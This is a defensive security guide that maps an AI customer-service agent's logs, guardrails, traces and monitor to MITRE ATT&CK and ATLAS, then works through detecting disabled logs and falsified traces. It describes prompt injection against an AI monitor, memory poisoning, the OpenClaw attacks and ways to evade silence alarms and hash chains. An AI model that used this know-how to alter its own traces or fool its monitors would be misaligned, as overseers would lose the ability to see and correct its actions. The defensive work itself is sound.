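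If different people could attack two parts of the same thing, the threat model needs a separate line for each part. For example, stopping the program that collects an agent trace usually takes administrator rights on the machine, while changing the stored trace may take only write access to a folder.

The four verbs in the third step lead to different answers. Altering a stored trace means changing the record of a step that happened, and falsifying it means adding a record of a step that didn't. Someone who can add entries but not edit existing ones can therefore falsify a trace but not alter it.

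The list of possible actors should come from the permission system, because job titles are a poor guide. It will usually include software accounts, such as the one used by the deployment pipeline to install new versions of the service. It should include the agent's own account, even if the team has no reason to expect an outside attacker to take it over. It should also include customers if their text ends up in a record that a model will read.

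### Twelve items for a customer-service agent

Suppose the retailer does this for its support assistant and ends up with twelve items. The example is invented, but the matches use real entries from ATT&CK v20 (T1685), ATT&CK v19 (the two sub-techniques) and ATLAS 2026.07.

| Item | Main threat | Nearest entry | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control-plane log | An intruder stops its export to long-term storage | T1685.002 Disable or Modify Cloud Log | Direct |
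| 2. Model-invocation log | An intruder turns it off | T1685.002 Disable or Modify Cloud Log | Direct |
| 3. Cloud firewall around the agent | An intruder opens a route to the internet | T1686.001 Cloud Firewall | Direct |
| 4. Approval rule for refunds over £50 | An intruder removes it from the agent's settings | AML.T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Direct |
| 5. Conversation history | Someone with a customer's login token deletes messages | AML.T0092 Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Direct |
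| 6. Guardrail settings | An intruder lowers a threshold or exempts attachments | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools | Analogy |
| 7. Training data for the fraud classifier | Fraudsters send in misleading reports | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Analogy |
| 8. Trace collector | An intruder stops it or makes it skip steps | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools | Analogy |
| 9. Agent's memory | A customer gets the agent to save a false rule | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Analogy |
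| 10. Stored agent trace | An attacker puts an invented step in place of a real one | T1685, in name only | Absent |
| 11. AI monitor that reads the traces | Text in a complaint tells it to ignore what follows | AML.T0051.001 Indirect prompt injection, in name only | Absent |
| 12. Request identifier | An attacker removes it or reuses an old one | AML.T0108 AI Agent, in name only | Absent |

The retailer's guardrail writes its decisions into the agent trace, so these don't have a row of their own.

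Some of the marks are debatable. The AI monitor's mark, for example, could reasonably move up to "analogy". The team should write down the reason for each mark, or the next reviewer will have to repeat the argument.

### 42% or 75%?

Five of the twelve items match directly, so direct coverage is 5/12, or 42%. Counting the analogies as well makes it 9/12, or 75%.

The 42% is the share of items for which the retailer has an entry written with that kind of safeguard or record in mind. The 75% is the share for which an analyst could find a suitable entry number to put in an incident report. Going by the 42%, seven items stay on the work list. A manager who sees only the 75% will conclude that three problems remain, and will drop the guardrail, the classifier's training data, the trace collector and the agent's memory from the list. The memory is the worst of these to drop, because a customer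 may be able to corrupt it by talking to the assistant.

Both figures also depend on how finely the team divided its list. If the retailer merged its two cloud logs into one item because they share an entry, direct coverage would fall to 4/11 (36%) and the broader figure to 8/11 (73%), even though the service hadn't changed. Reclassifying the AI monitor as "analogy" in the original list would raise the broader figure from 75% to 83%. The percentages are useful for tracking one list over time, but comparing them between companies would be close to meaningless. They also measure only framework coverage, so the retailer could score 100% and have no working alerts.

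### Which gaps come first

The seven items without a direct match can be ranked by how little access an attacker needs and how much evidence an investigator loses. The rankings below are judgements about this retailer, and the order would be different for a company with different permissions.

| Item | Access needed | Rank by access (1 = least) | Evidence lost | Rank by evidence (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
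| AI monitor | The ability to send a complaint | 1 | None from the log, but nobody gets an alert | 5 |
| Agent's memory | The ability to ask questions, some of which the agent must save | 2 | Where a false rule came from | 4 |
| Classifier's training data | Repeated customer reports that reach the training set | 3 | Very little, if the retailer keeps old datasets | 7 |
| Request identifier | Control of one tool or service that passes it on | 4 | Who asked for each action | 2 |
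| Stored agent trace | Write access to the trace store | 5 | What the agent really did | 1 |
| Guardrail settings | Permission to edit the guardrail | 6 | Very little, because the control-plane log records the change | 6 |
| Trace collector | Administrator rights on the agent's machine | 7 | Every step after it stops, though the gap is visible | 3 |

The falsified trace ranks above the stopped collector for damage to evidence because an investigator who notices a gap knows to look elsewhere, but has no reason to doubt a convincing false step that leads to the wrong answer.

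Looking for a control that deals with several items at once is more useful than adding the two ranks together, which leaves four of the seven items tied on six points. The retailer could put a gateway between the agent and its tools and run the gateway under a separate account. The gateway would record every call and reject any without a valid request identifier, which would help with both item 10 and item 12. After that, the retailer could keep untouched copies of the text its monitor reads, along with earlier versions of the agent's memory.

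Neither ranking measures harm. Weakening the guardrail ranks low on both, yet it could expose every customer who uses the assistant. It is also one of the easiest problems to fix, because the retailer already has the log it needs for an alert.

### A complete local entry

A local entry for the guardrail is worth writing, although a strict reading of the procedure wouldn't require one because T1685 covers the guardrail by analogy. T1685 doesn't specify which permission and which log events matter, so an engineer would otherwise have to work them out. The entry below uses ATT&CK's format with a few added fields.

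| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and name | RET-01, Weaken Guardrail Configuration |
| Parent technique | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools (ATT&CK v20), under Defense Impairment (TA0112) |
| Description | An adversary changes a guardrail's settings so that it blocks less. They may lower a threshold, remove a blocked topic, exempt attachments or disconnect the guardrail from the model. The guardrail may keep running and logging. This entry excludes prompts that get past an unchanged guardrail, and tampering with the guardrail's log. |
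| Required access | Permission to edit the guardrail or to choose which guardrail the assistant uses. At present, two administrators and the deployment pipeline have it. |
| Evidence level | Unconfirmed. Published permissions would allow the attack, but the team has found no demonstration or incident. |
| Log source | Control-plane log, for changes to the guardrail; agent trace, for the share of inputs it blocks; version control, for the approved settings |
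| Mitigation | Let only the pipeline edit the guardrail (M1018 User Account Management). Require a second person to approve each change, and reapply the approved settings every night (M1054 Software Configuration). Compare live and approved settings every week (M1047 Audit). |
| Analytic | Raise an alert when any account except the pipeline changes the guardrail, or when the pipeline changes it without an approved request. Raise the severity if the new setting blocks less than the old one, or if the same account changed a logging setting in the previous 24 hours. |
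| Adjustable parts | The list of permitted accounts, the 24-hour window, and the list of changes that count as blocking less |
| Test | In a test copy of the service, a tester lowers one threshold. The alert must reach the on-call analyst within 15 minutes and name the tester's account. |
| Review | Monthly against ATLAS, and after each main release of ATT&CK |

None of ATLAS's three labels fits the evidence level, because an article about what a permission allows doesn't meet even the standard for "Feasible". ATLAS labels the related attack on an agent's approval settings "Demonstrated", but the team shouldn't use that label for an attack on a different safeguard. If the retailer's own test succeeds on a realistic copy of the service, the retailer could record the attack as demonstrated on that copy.

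The three mitigation numbers come from MITRE's entry for T1685, which recommends change management for firewall rules and similar settings. Reapplying a guardrail's settings every night adapts the entry's advice on restarting log forwarding. But an administrator who tightens the guardrail during an attack will lose the change overnight unless they also update the approved version.

The field for adjustable parts follows ATT&CK's detection pages. In MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025), the first analytic specifies the logs it needs and what to look for in each. It also lists "mutable elements", including the roles allowed to change logging. Without such a list, RET-01 would raise an alert for every legitimate change by a new administrator, and someone would soon turn it off.

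RET-01 would miss some changes. For example, a cloud provider might update the model behind the guardrail and alter what it blocks without touching the customer's settings. The alert would also fail if the intruder had already stopped the control-plane export that feeds it, which is another reason to give item 1 a working alert first.

The number is deliberately unlike MITRE's, because an entry called T1685.007 would cause a conflict if MITRE later used that number for something else.

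### Review dates

ATLAS changes monthly and ATT&CK twice a year, so it would make sense for the retailer to do a short monthly check of ATLAS for the seven items without a direct match, and a full review of all twelve items after each main ATT&CK release. MITRE published the last two main releases on 28 April and 13 October 2026, so May and November would be good months for the full review.

Part of the full review is looking for entries that MITRE has withdrawn. MITRE's April 2026 notes distinguish three cases, each of which calls for a different response:

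- A revoked entry has a replacement, so the team can follow the link and check that the new text still fits.
- A deprecated entry is out of use and has no replacement, so the team has to choose another match or write a local entry.
- A deleted entry is no longer in the data at all, which can break software that expects to find it.

Teams should keep their old mappings because a withdrawn technique can return. In v20, MITRE brought back a technique for mobile devices that had last appeared in v11.

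The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a comparison of ATT&CK v18 and v19, made with its ATT&CK Sync tool, that shows how the text of individual entries changed. The ATLAS project keeps its own copy of the ATT&CK Sync code on GitHub, where MITRE also offers ATLAS data in the formats that ATT&CK's charting tool uses. Someone still has to decide whether an entry's new wording covers a falsified trace.

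### How a local entry becomes a shared one

A local entry helps one company. The frameworks accept outside contributions, but their standards of evidence differ a good deal.

ATT&CK is the harder of the two. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, it doesn't accept hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations or behaviour that only red teams have used. A contributor has to describe the behaviour, provide evidence that real adversaries used it, name the closest existing technique and explain how the behaviour differs from it. MITRE also asks which entries the contributor checked, and the retailer could answer that from its mapping table.

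This is stricter than the rule Strom and colleagues described, which allowed techniques not yet seen in use. MITRE recommends their paper on the same page, so it is unclear how strictly MITRE applies the newer wording. A contributor should plan for the stricter version, which RET-01 would fail. Even with a real incident to cite, MITRE would most likely add it as another example under T1685, since it says it uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries.

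ATLAS is more promising because it accepts demonstrations. MITRE takes new case studies and comments on existing entries, and it collects incident reports through a separate database. Three sets of contributions show what this process can produce.

#### Zenity

MITRE worked with Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, on the agent techniques in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. That release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Two of these, Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, are the nearest entries for items 4 and 9 in the retailer's list. MITRE added the entry for chat history later. If the retailer had mapped the same twelve items in August 2025, only the two cloud logs and the firewall would have matched directly, for a score of 25%.

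Zenity also lists five techniques that it helped shape in the first ATLAS update of 2026:

- hiding commands in traffic to an AI service (AML.T0096);
- collecting passwords and keys through an agent's tools (AML.T0098);
- leaving false or malicious data where an agent will find it (AML.T0099);
- luring AI browsers into harmful clicks (AML.T0100);
- destroying data through an agent's tools (AML.T0101).

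The first technique came from a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Zenity also contributed to that case study. This suggests that a well-documented case is a good way to get a technique into ATLAS. None of the five techniques is mainly about safeguards or records, though the last could cover an attacker telling an agent to delete its own trace. Zenity has a commercial interest in drawing attention to agent threats, which may affect which gaps it chooses to fill.

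#### The Secure AI project

Secure AI is a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which pools research from companies and other organisations. Sundar (2024) reported in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* that the project began on 11 June 2024. Sixteen member organisations supported the first year's work, according to *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025).

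That September, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced the first results, which included a form for reporting AI incidents and new case studies. One case study covered ShadowRay, a data leak involving Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines.

By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter had also reported more than ten new mitigations, more than twenty case studies and an easier way for outsiders to propose entries. The project had started writing playbooks for rehearsing attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. The submission process is probably the most useful part for a team outside the Center, because the team can propose an entry without joining.

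#### The OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw dated between 25 January and 3 February. ATLAS therefore had case studies within 15 days of the oldest attack, whereas ATT&CK took 26 months to add the technique Query Public AI Services.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and used them to read stored credentials and run commands. In the second, researchers published a malicious add-on and exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make it look popular. It was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour. In the third, a single click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the computer itself. In the fourth, researchers at HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. The agent carried these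 into its later system prompts, which let the researchers keep sending it instructions.

The third case supports the retailer's direct match for item 4, because the attacker disables the same kind of approval that the refund rule provides. In the investigation, MITRE listed Modify AI Agent Configuration under Defense Evasion but gave its mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". A team that copied the entry in February would have had a number and a description but would have had to write the mitigation itself.

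Researchers carried out all four attacks, so under ATT&CK's current rule none would qualify without evidence of criminal use. Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team identified "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on, and MITRE's report names prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration as common ones. But four demonstrations are a small sample, and researchers may prefer different methods from criminals, so the investigation provides limited evidence about real attackers.

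MITRE also announced seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table doesn't mark them and also includes older techniques such as Modify AI Agent Configuration. MITRE adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". Readers who want to cite the seven can check the creation dates in the ATLAS data.

If the retailer wanted to contribute a case study, the best candidate would be item 10, the falsified trace. The retailer could run the attack on a test copy of the assistant, show what the trace and the gateway each recorded, and submit the result without any customer data.

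### Common errors

The use of retired identifiers is the easiest mistake to find. Elastic's software flags any rule that still uses T1562 or another number revoked in v19. A team should still keep the old numbers, because useful material remains under them. For example, *T1562.008 Disable or Modify Cloud Logs*, a Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapping for v17.1, links the technique to a Cloud Security Alliance control that requires the provider and the customer each to enforce formal approval. Someone who searches only for the replacement number, T1685.002, will miss this mapping.

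Mapping by title alone is a harder mistake to spot. Zenity describes AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) as an attacker leaving malicious content where an agent will pick it up, with the aim of misleading the agent. Someone who read only the title could mistake it for the right entry for a tool that feeds false results into a trace. Relying on titles can also cause errors in a simple script. MITRE changed "Disable or Modify Cloud Logs" to "Disable or Modify Cloud Log" when it renumbered the technique, so a script that looks for the exact old title will report that the entry is gone.

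Another mistake is to map a technique to a component instead of to what the attacker did to it. If a team links "guardrail" to T1685, its software may file every successful jailbreak as a disabled defence, although in most of them the guardrail was working as configured. The mapping table therefore needs its threat column, and analysts should check it before they copy a technique number into an incident report.

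## Does a technique marked as covered get detected in practice?

A technique marked as covered often goes undetected in practice. Most charts mark a technique as covered once someone has linked a detection rule to it, but the rule may contain an error, lack data or recognise only one version of the attack. Log tampering is even harder to detect, because an attacker who succeeds removes the data that the rule needs.

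### What a coloured cell contains

Teams often store their charts as files that MITRE's charting tool can display. In one such file, MITRE's *Volt Typhoon (G1017)*, a coloured cell consists of a technique number, a comment, a score of 1 and a colour. The colour means that MITRE has recorded the Volt Typhoon group using the technique. A security team could colour the same cell because it has a detection rule for the technique, because that rule passed a test last week or because a supplier has promised one.

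Some charts start from a count of rules. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules four public collections contain for each technique. The counts help a team find rules to borrow, but ten rules might all match the same program name.

The security company Conifers assessed 14,652 detections among its customers and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention, according to Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026). Some rules had conditions that could never be true, and others searched the wrong table or a data source that had stopped sending data. All of them still appeared as deployed on a dashboard. Conifers has a commercial interest in finding such faults. Its 47% also includes duplicated and noisy rules that may still catch an attacker, so it isn't the share of rules that fail to fire. The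 rules without data matter most here, because an intruder who turns off a log causes the same fault deliberately.

A coverage chart can also hide gaps when it leaves out sub-techniques. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) describes a trial in which the security company UltraViolet Cyber found a way to raise a customer's coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (26.6%) to 136 (61.3%). ATT&CK v19 has 222 techniques for company networks and cloud services, not counting sub-techniques. On a chart without sub-techniques, one rule for disabled antivirus programs would be enough to colour T1685, and a manager could not see that the company lacked an alert for disabled cloud logs. UltraViolet says it also checks that rules can fire against the customer's data, which is a better standard than a tag. It maps rules to ATLAS as well, but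 the announcement includes no test results for AI services.

### One technique, several routes

A working detection rule may recognise only one of several ways to carry out a technique. The consultancy SpecterOps calls these ways "execution modalities" and argues in its *Part 13* (2024) that a single test case is therefore not enough to establish coverage.

The security company Picus ran more than 338 million simulated attacks in live company systems in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that defences blocked the password-stealing tool Mimikatz 94% of the time when it used its best-known route, 17% when it read other parts of memory, and 3% when it read the Windows registry, a database of system settings. These figures measure blocking, not detection, and even the 94% applies to one known build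 of the tool. But a team that tested only the first route would have greatly overestimated how well its defences block Mimikatz.

Feffer's two measures, implementation coverage and detection quality (how good the signal is), are meant to expose this problem. For example, Feffer notes that an intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, the registry, a command-line program or an XML file. A rule that recognises only the command-line program would cover one of these four implementations.

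The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published two case studies on this problem. The first covers 144 analytics that use Windows Security logs and are written in Sigma, an open format for detection rules. It concludes that a link to ATT&CK doesn't show the depth or quality of the detection behind it. The second examines Volt Typhoon's behaviour and concludes that high technique coverage can hide missing implementations, as well as signals that are easy to evade or common in normal work. Volt Typhoon is a suitable subject because, according to a joint government advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), it adapts its methods to each victim.

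Both case studies concern Windows, so they don't measure how well anyone detects attacks on AI services. Applying the method to AI services would take new groundwork. Feffer's team catalogued implementations from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, then linked them to individual fields in Sysmon and Windows Security events. A rule for a model-invocation log wouldn't use those fields.

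The Secure AI project has started on practical tests with its playbooks for prompt injection, whose code lets the tester choose the model. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the project plans to add such tests to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating simulated attacks. A prompt injection test checks whether a chatbot resists hidden instructions, so a company could pass it without having any alert for a disabled log.

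### When the attack removes its own evidence

Most detection rules look for something that appears in the data, such as a login from an unusual country, so they find nothing new after an intruder turns off the log they read. Suppose the retailer has twenty rules for its support assistant, and fourteen of them read the model-invocation log. An intruder who turns off that log disables all fourteen at once, but the chart still marks their techniques as covered.

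A defender's first chance to notice a disabled defence or an altered log is the change itself, which usually leaves a record in a different log, such as CloudTrail for Bedrock. An alert on that record is fast and identifies the account responsible, unless the intruder has already stopped the export that feeds the alert. An agent that edits a trace file on its own machine may leave no record anywhere else.

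The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) warns that some log sources capture a behaviour only in brittle, noisy or delayed ways. Delay gives an intruder more time to destroy logs before they are copied elsewhere. For example, if a log entry takes an hour to be copied off the machine, the intruder can delete the original during that time.

The second opportunity for detection is the gap in the records after logging stops. An alert on missing records doesn't depend on how the intruder stopped the log, so it also covers methods nobody has thought of. It is hard to decide how long the gap should be before it triggers an alert.

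### How long is too quiet?

Suppose the retailer's assistant writes an average of two trace records an hour, and the records arrive independently at a steady rate. The number of records in an hour then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of an hour with none is e⁻², or about 13.5%. An alarm on every empty hour would go off falsely about 24 × 0.135 = 3.2 times a day, and analysts would soon stop looking at it.

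The retailer could wait for a longer gap in the records. The chance of no records in w hours is e⁻²ʷ, which falls quickly as w grows.

| Length of window | Chance that it is empty | False alarms | Longest wait after logging stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 3.2 a day | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | One every 4.5 days | 4 hours |
| 3 hours | 0.25% | One every 50 days | 6 hours |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | One every 16 months | 8 hours |

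The alarm can take up to twice the window's length to go off. If an intruder stops the log just after a record arrives early in one window, that window isn't empty, so the alarm goes off only at the end of the next.

A three-hour window is a weaker compromise than it looks because customers sleep at night. If the assistant writes 3.8 records an hour during the day and 0.2 at night, it still averages two an hour over 24 hours, but an alert for every empty hour would raise about ten false alarms a day, nearly all at night. The retailer could set different windows for day and night, though an intruder could exploit the longer one.

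Silence alarms are also poor at catching selective deletion. With four-hour windows, an intruder who removed half of all records at random would trigger the alarm only about once every nine days. Removing a single incriminating record would have almost no effect on the alarm.

### Scheduled test records

A better approach is to send a test record at a fixed interval, so that a quiet log is no longer ambiguous. If the retailer sends one every ten minutes, each hour of the log should contain six test records, however few customers write in.

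Some test records will get lost for ordinary reasons. If one in a thousand goes missing, an alarm on every missing record would go off falsely about once a week. If the alarm waits for two missing in a row, and losses are independent, it would go off falsely about once every 19 years. Detection could then take up to 20 minutes, plus the time records normally take to arrive. In practice, a network fault would block several test records together and set off the alarm without an attack, but the log would have stopped working and somebody would need to fix it.

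The test record has to take the same route as a real one. A program that writes "still running" straight into the log store would keep doing so even after an intruder turned off the model-invocation log. To test that log, the retailer should send the model a short prompt containing a random code, then check that the code appears in the stored prompt text. This would also detect an intruder who leaves logging on but stops it from recording text. On Bedrock, the retailer would need a separate test for each Region and each log destination.

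A careful intruder could let the test records through and remove the others, so the team should also compare the invocation log with the control-plane log at regular intervals.

### Hash chains

Missing records aren't the only problem, since an intruder can also change a record and leave the total the same. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns any input into a short code of fixed length, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find a different input that gives the same code. In a chain, the code for each record depends on the record and on the previous code:

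hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record and hᵢ is its hash. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. Suppose the assistant's trace contains three records:

- r₁, "looked up the order", with h₁ = H(h₀, r₁);
- r₂, "refunded £400", with h₂ = H(h₁, r₂);
- r₃, "closed the complaint", with h₃ = H(h₂, r₃).

An attacker changes the refund in r₂ to £40. If they leave the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates h₂ will get a different value from the one in the file. A more careful attacker also recalculates h₂ and then h₃, which takes no secret knowledge. The hashes then match the altered records, so checking the file against itself doesn't reveal the change.

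However, the new h₃ differs from the original. If the retailer sent the original h₃ to another system when the assistant wrote the record, comparing the two values exposes the change. The comparison also reveals whether someone has deleted r₃, because the file would then end at h₂. Without a copy stored away from the agent, the chain protects only against accidents and careless intruders.

The comparison shows that something in the three records changed, but not what the original contained. If the retailer also holds h₁ and h₂ elsewhere, it can tell that the first difference is in r₂. To recover the £400, it needs a separate copy of the record itself.

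If the latest hash leaves the machine every five minutes, an attacker can rewrite anything the agent has logged since the last transfer without being detected. An attacker who can't rewrite the chain might turn it off instead, as an intruder can turn off log-file validation in AWS, so a hash that doesn't arrive on time should also raise an alert.

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the assistant's software never wrote the refund to the trace, r₁ and r₃ would form a valid chain of two records. A chain also can't show whether a record is true. If a malicious refund tool paid £400 but reported £40, the trace would contain "refunded £40" from the start, and the chain would protect the wrong amount from later changes. To find either problem, the retailer has to compare the trace with a record from outside the agent, such as the payment provider's statement.

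### Storage that only accepts new records

Write-only storage here means that an account can add records but can't read, change or delete existing ones. If the agent's trace collector sends each record to such a store as soon as it is written, an attacker who takes over the agent can still send false records but can't change or delete the earlier ones.

Permission to upload files may not be strict enough for this, because in many cloud file stores an account that can upload a file can also overwrite an existing file of the same name. The retailer would need to keep old versions or lock each file for a fixed period. An attacker could also flood the file store with worthless records, so it needs a limit on volume and an alert when the limit is near.

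The store should belong to a separate cloud account with its own administrators. Otherwise, anyone who gains administrator rights over the assistant may be able to remove the lock or delete the whole store. The retailer could divide the permissions as follows:

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Trace collector | Add records | Read, overwrite or delete them |
| Administrators of the assistant | Change the assistant and its logging settings | Change the separate store |
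| Investigators | Read records | Add, overwrite or delete them |
| Administrators of the store | Change the retention period, with a second person's approval | Change the assistant |

Anyone who wanted to misuse the assistant and then erase the earlier records would have to compromise at least two of these roles.

Bedrock makes this arrangement slightly harder because its invocation log has to go to a destination in the same account first, and the retailer then has to copy it to the separate account. If an intruder changes a file before the retailer copies it, the separate store will preserve the altered version, so the copying should happen within minutes rather than overnight.

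### Rehearsing a disabled log safely

A team can find out whether its alerts work by using the technique against its own systems. For Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002), it should do this in a test account that contains no customer data and has the same alert rules, log forwarding and on-call arrangements as the live one. The test account needs a spending limit and should have no access to the live service. The team should also agree in advance who can stop the test and when it will end.

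The retailer could run the test in six steps:

1. Save the current logging settings and confirm that someone other than the tester can restore them.
2. Send a harmless request with a unique code, and check that it arrives in the log and the separate copy.
3. Using an account created for the test, turn off one log.
4. Send several more coded requests while the log is off.
5. Wait for the alerts and let the on-call analyst respond.
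6. Restore the settings, then send a final coded request to check that logging has resumed.

An analyst who receives an alert during a detection test should treat it as real until the test leader confirms otherwise. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a suspicious scan to an approved test and then advised letting the run continue. Exempting the test account from alerts would avoid disturbing anyone, but the test would no longer show whether the technique gets detected.

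### What a pass requires

A single verdict on whether a technique is detected leaves out too much. *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape*, by the security company NetSPI, recommends finding the places where detection doesn't lead to alerting or response. A rule can match the event and still send its alert to a mailbox that nobody reads. Packt's *Using validation results* adds that the attack may trigger a different rule from the one the team expected. That is useful to know, but the expected rule still hasn't passed, and somebody could later delete the other rule without realising that the team depended on it.

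The table lists what the retailer might require for two of its logs. A pass for one log doesn't count for the other, because each has its own settings.

| Stage | Exported control-plane log | Model-invocation log |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | A coded administrative event reaches the separate store | A coded prompt and its response reach the separate store, with the caller's identity |
| The change | A record outside the stopped export names the tester's account and the time | The control-plane log names the tester's account and the time |
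| Alert | The expected rule reaches the analyst within 15 minutes | The expected rule does the same, and a second alarm goes off when coded prompts stop arriving |
| Response | The analyst restores the export and recovers the missing events from the provider's built-in history | The analyst restores the log and uses the control-plane log to list the calls whose text is missing |
| Afterwards | A new coded event arrives | A new coded prompt arrives with its full text |

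The two logs need different standards at the response stage because the provider's history can't restore missing prompts. If the retailer needs the text of those prompts, it has to keep a second record, for example at a gateway in front of the model.

One successful test run covers only one way of disabling the log. On Bedrock, an intruder could delete the logging configuration, overwrite it to record less, delete the storage it points to, or remove the service's permission to write there. Elastic's rule for deleted or overwritten configurations should detect the first two, so its implementation coverage for these four methods is 2/4. Coded prompts should expose all four, because in each case their text doesn't reach the log, but they are slower and don't identify who made the change. The retailer would do well to use both and test all four methods.

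Testing should also cover the opposite case, in which the deployment pipeline makes an approved change to the logging settings. If that change triggers the same urgent alert as the tester's change, analysts will learn to dismiss the alert.

A passing result also goes out of date. Rutger de Boer, chief technology officer of DTX, told Help Net Security that detections usually fail because the data they rely on changes, not because somebody wrote them badly. The retailer should therefore repeat the test after any change to the model endpoint, the log format or the forwarding route, and record the date of the last pass on its chart.
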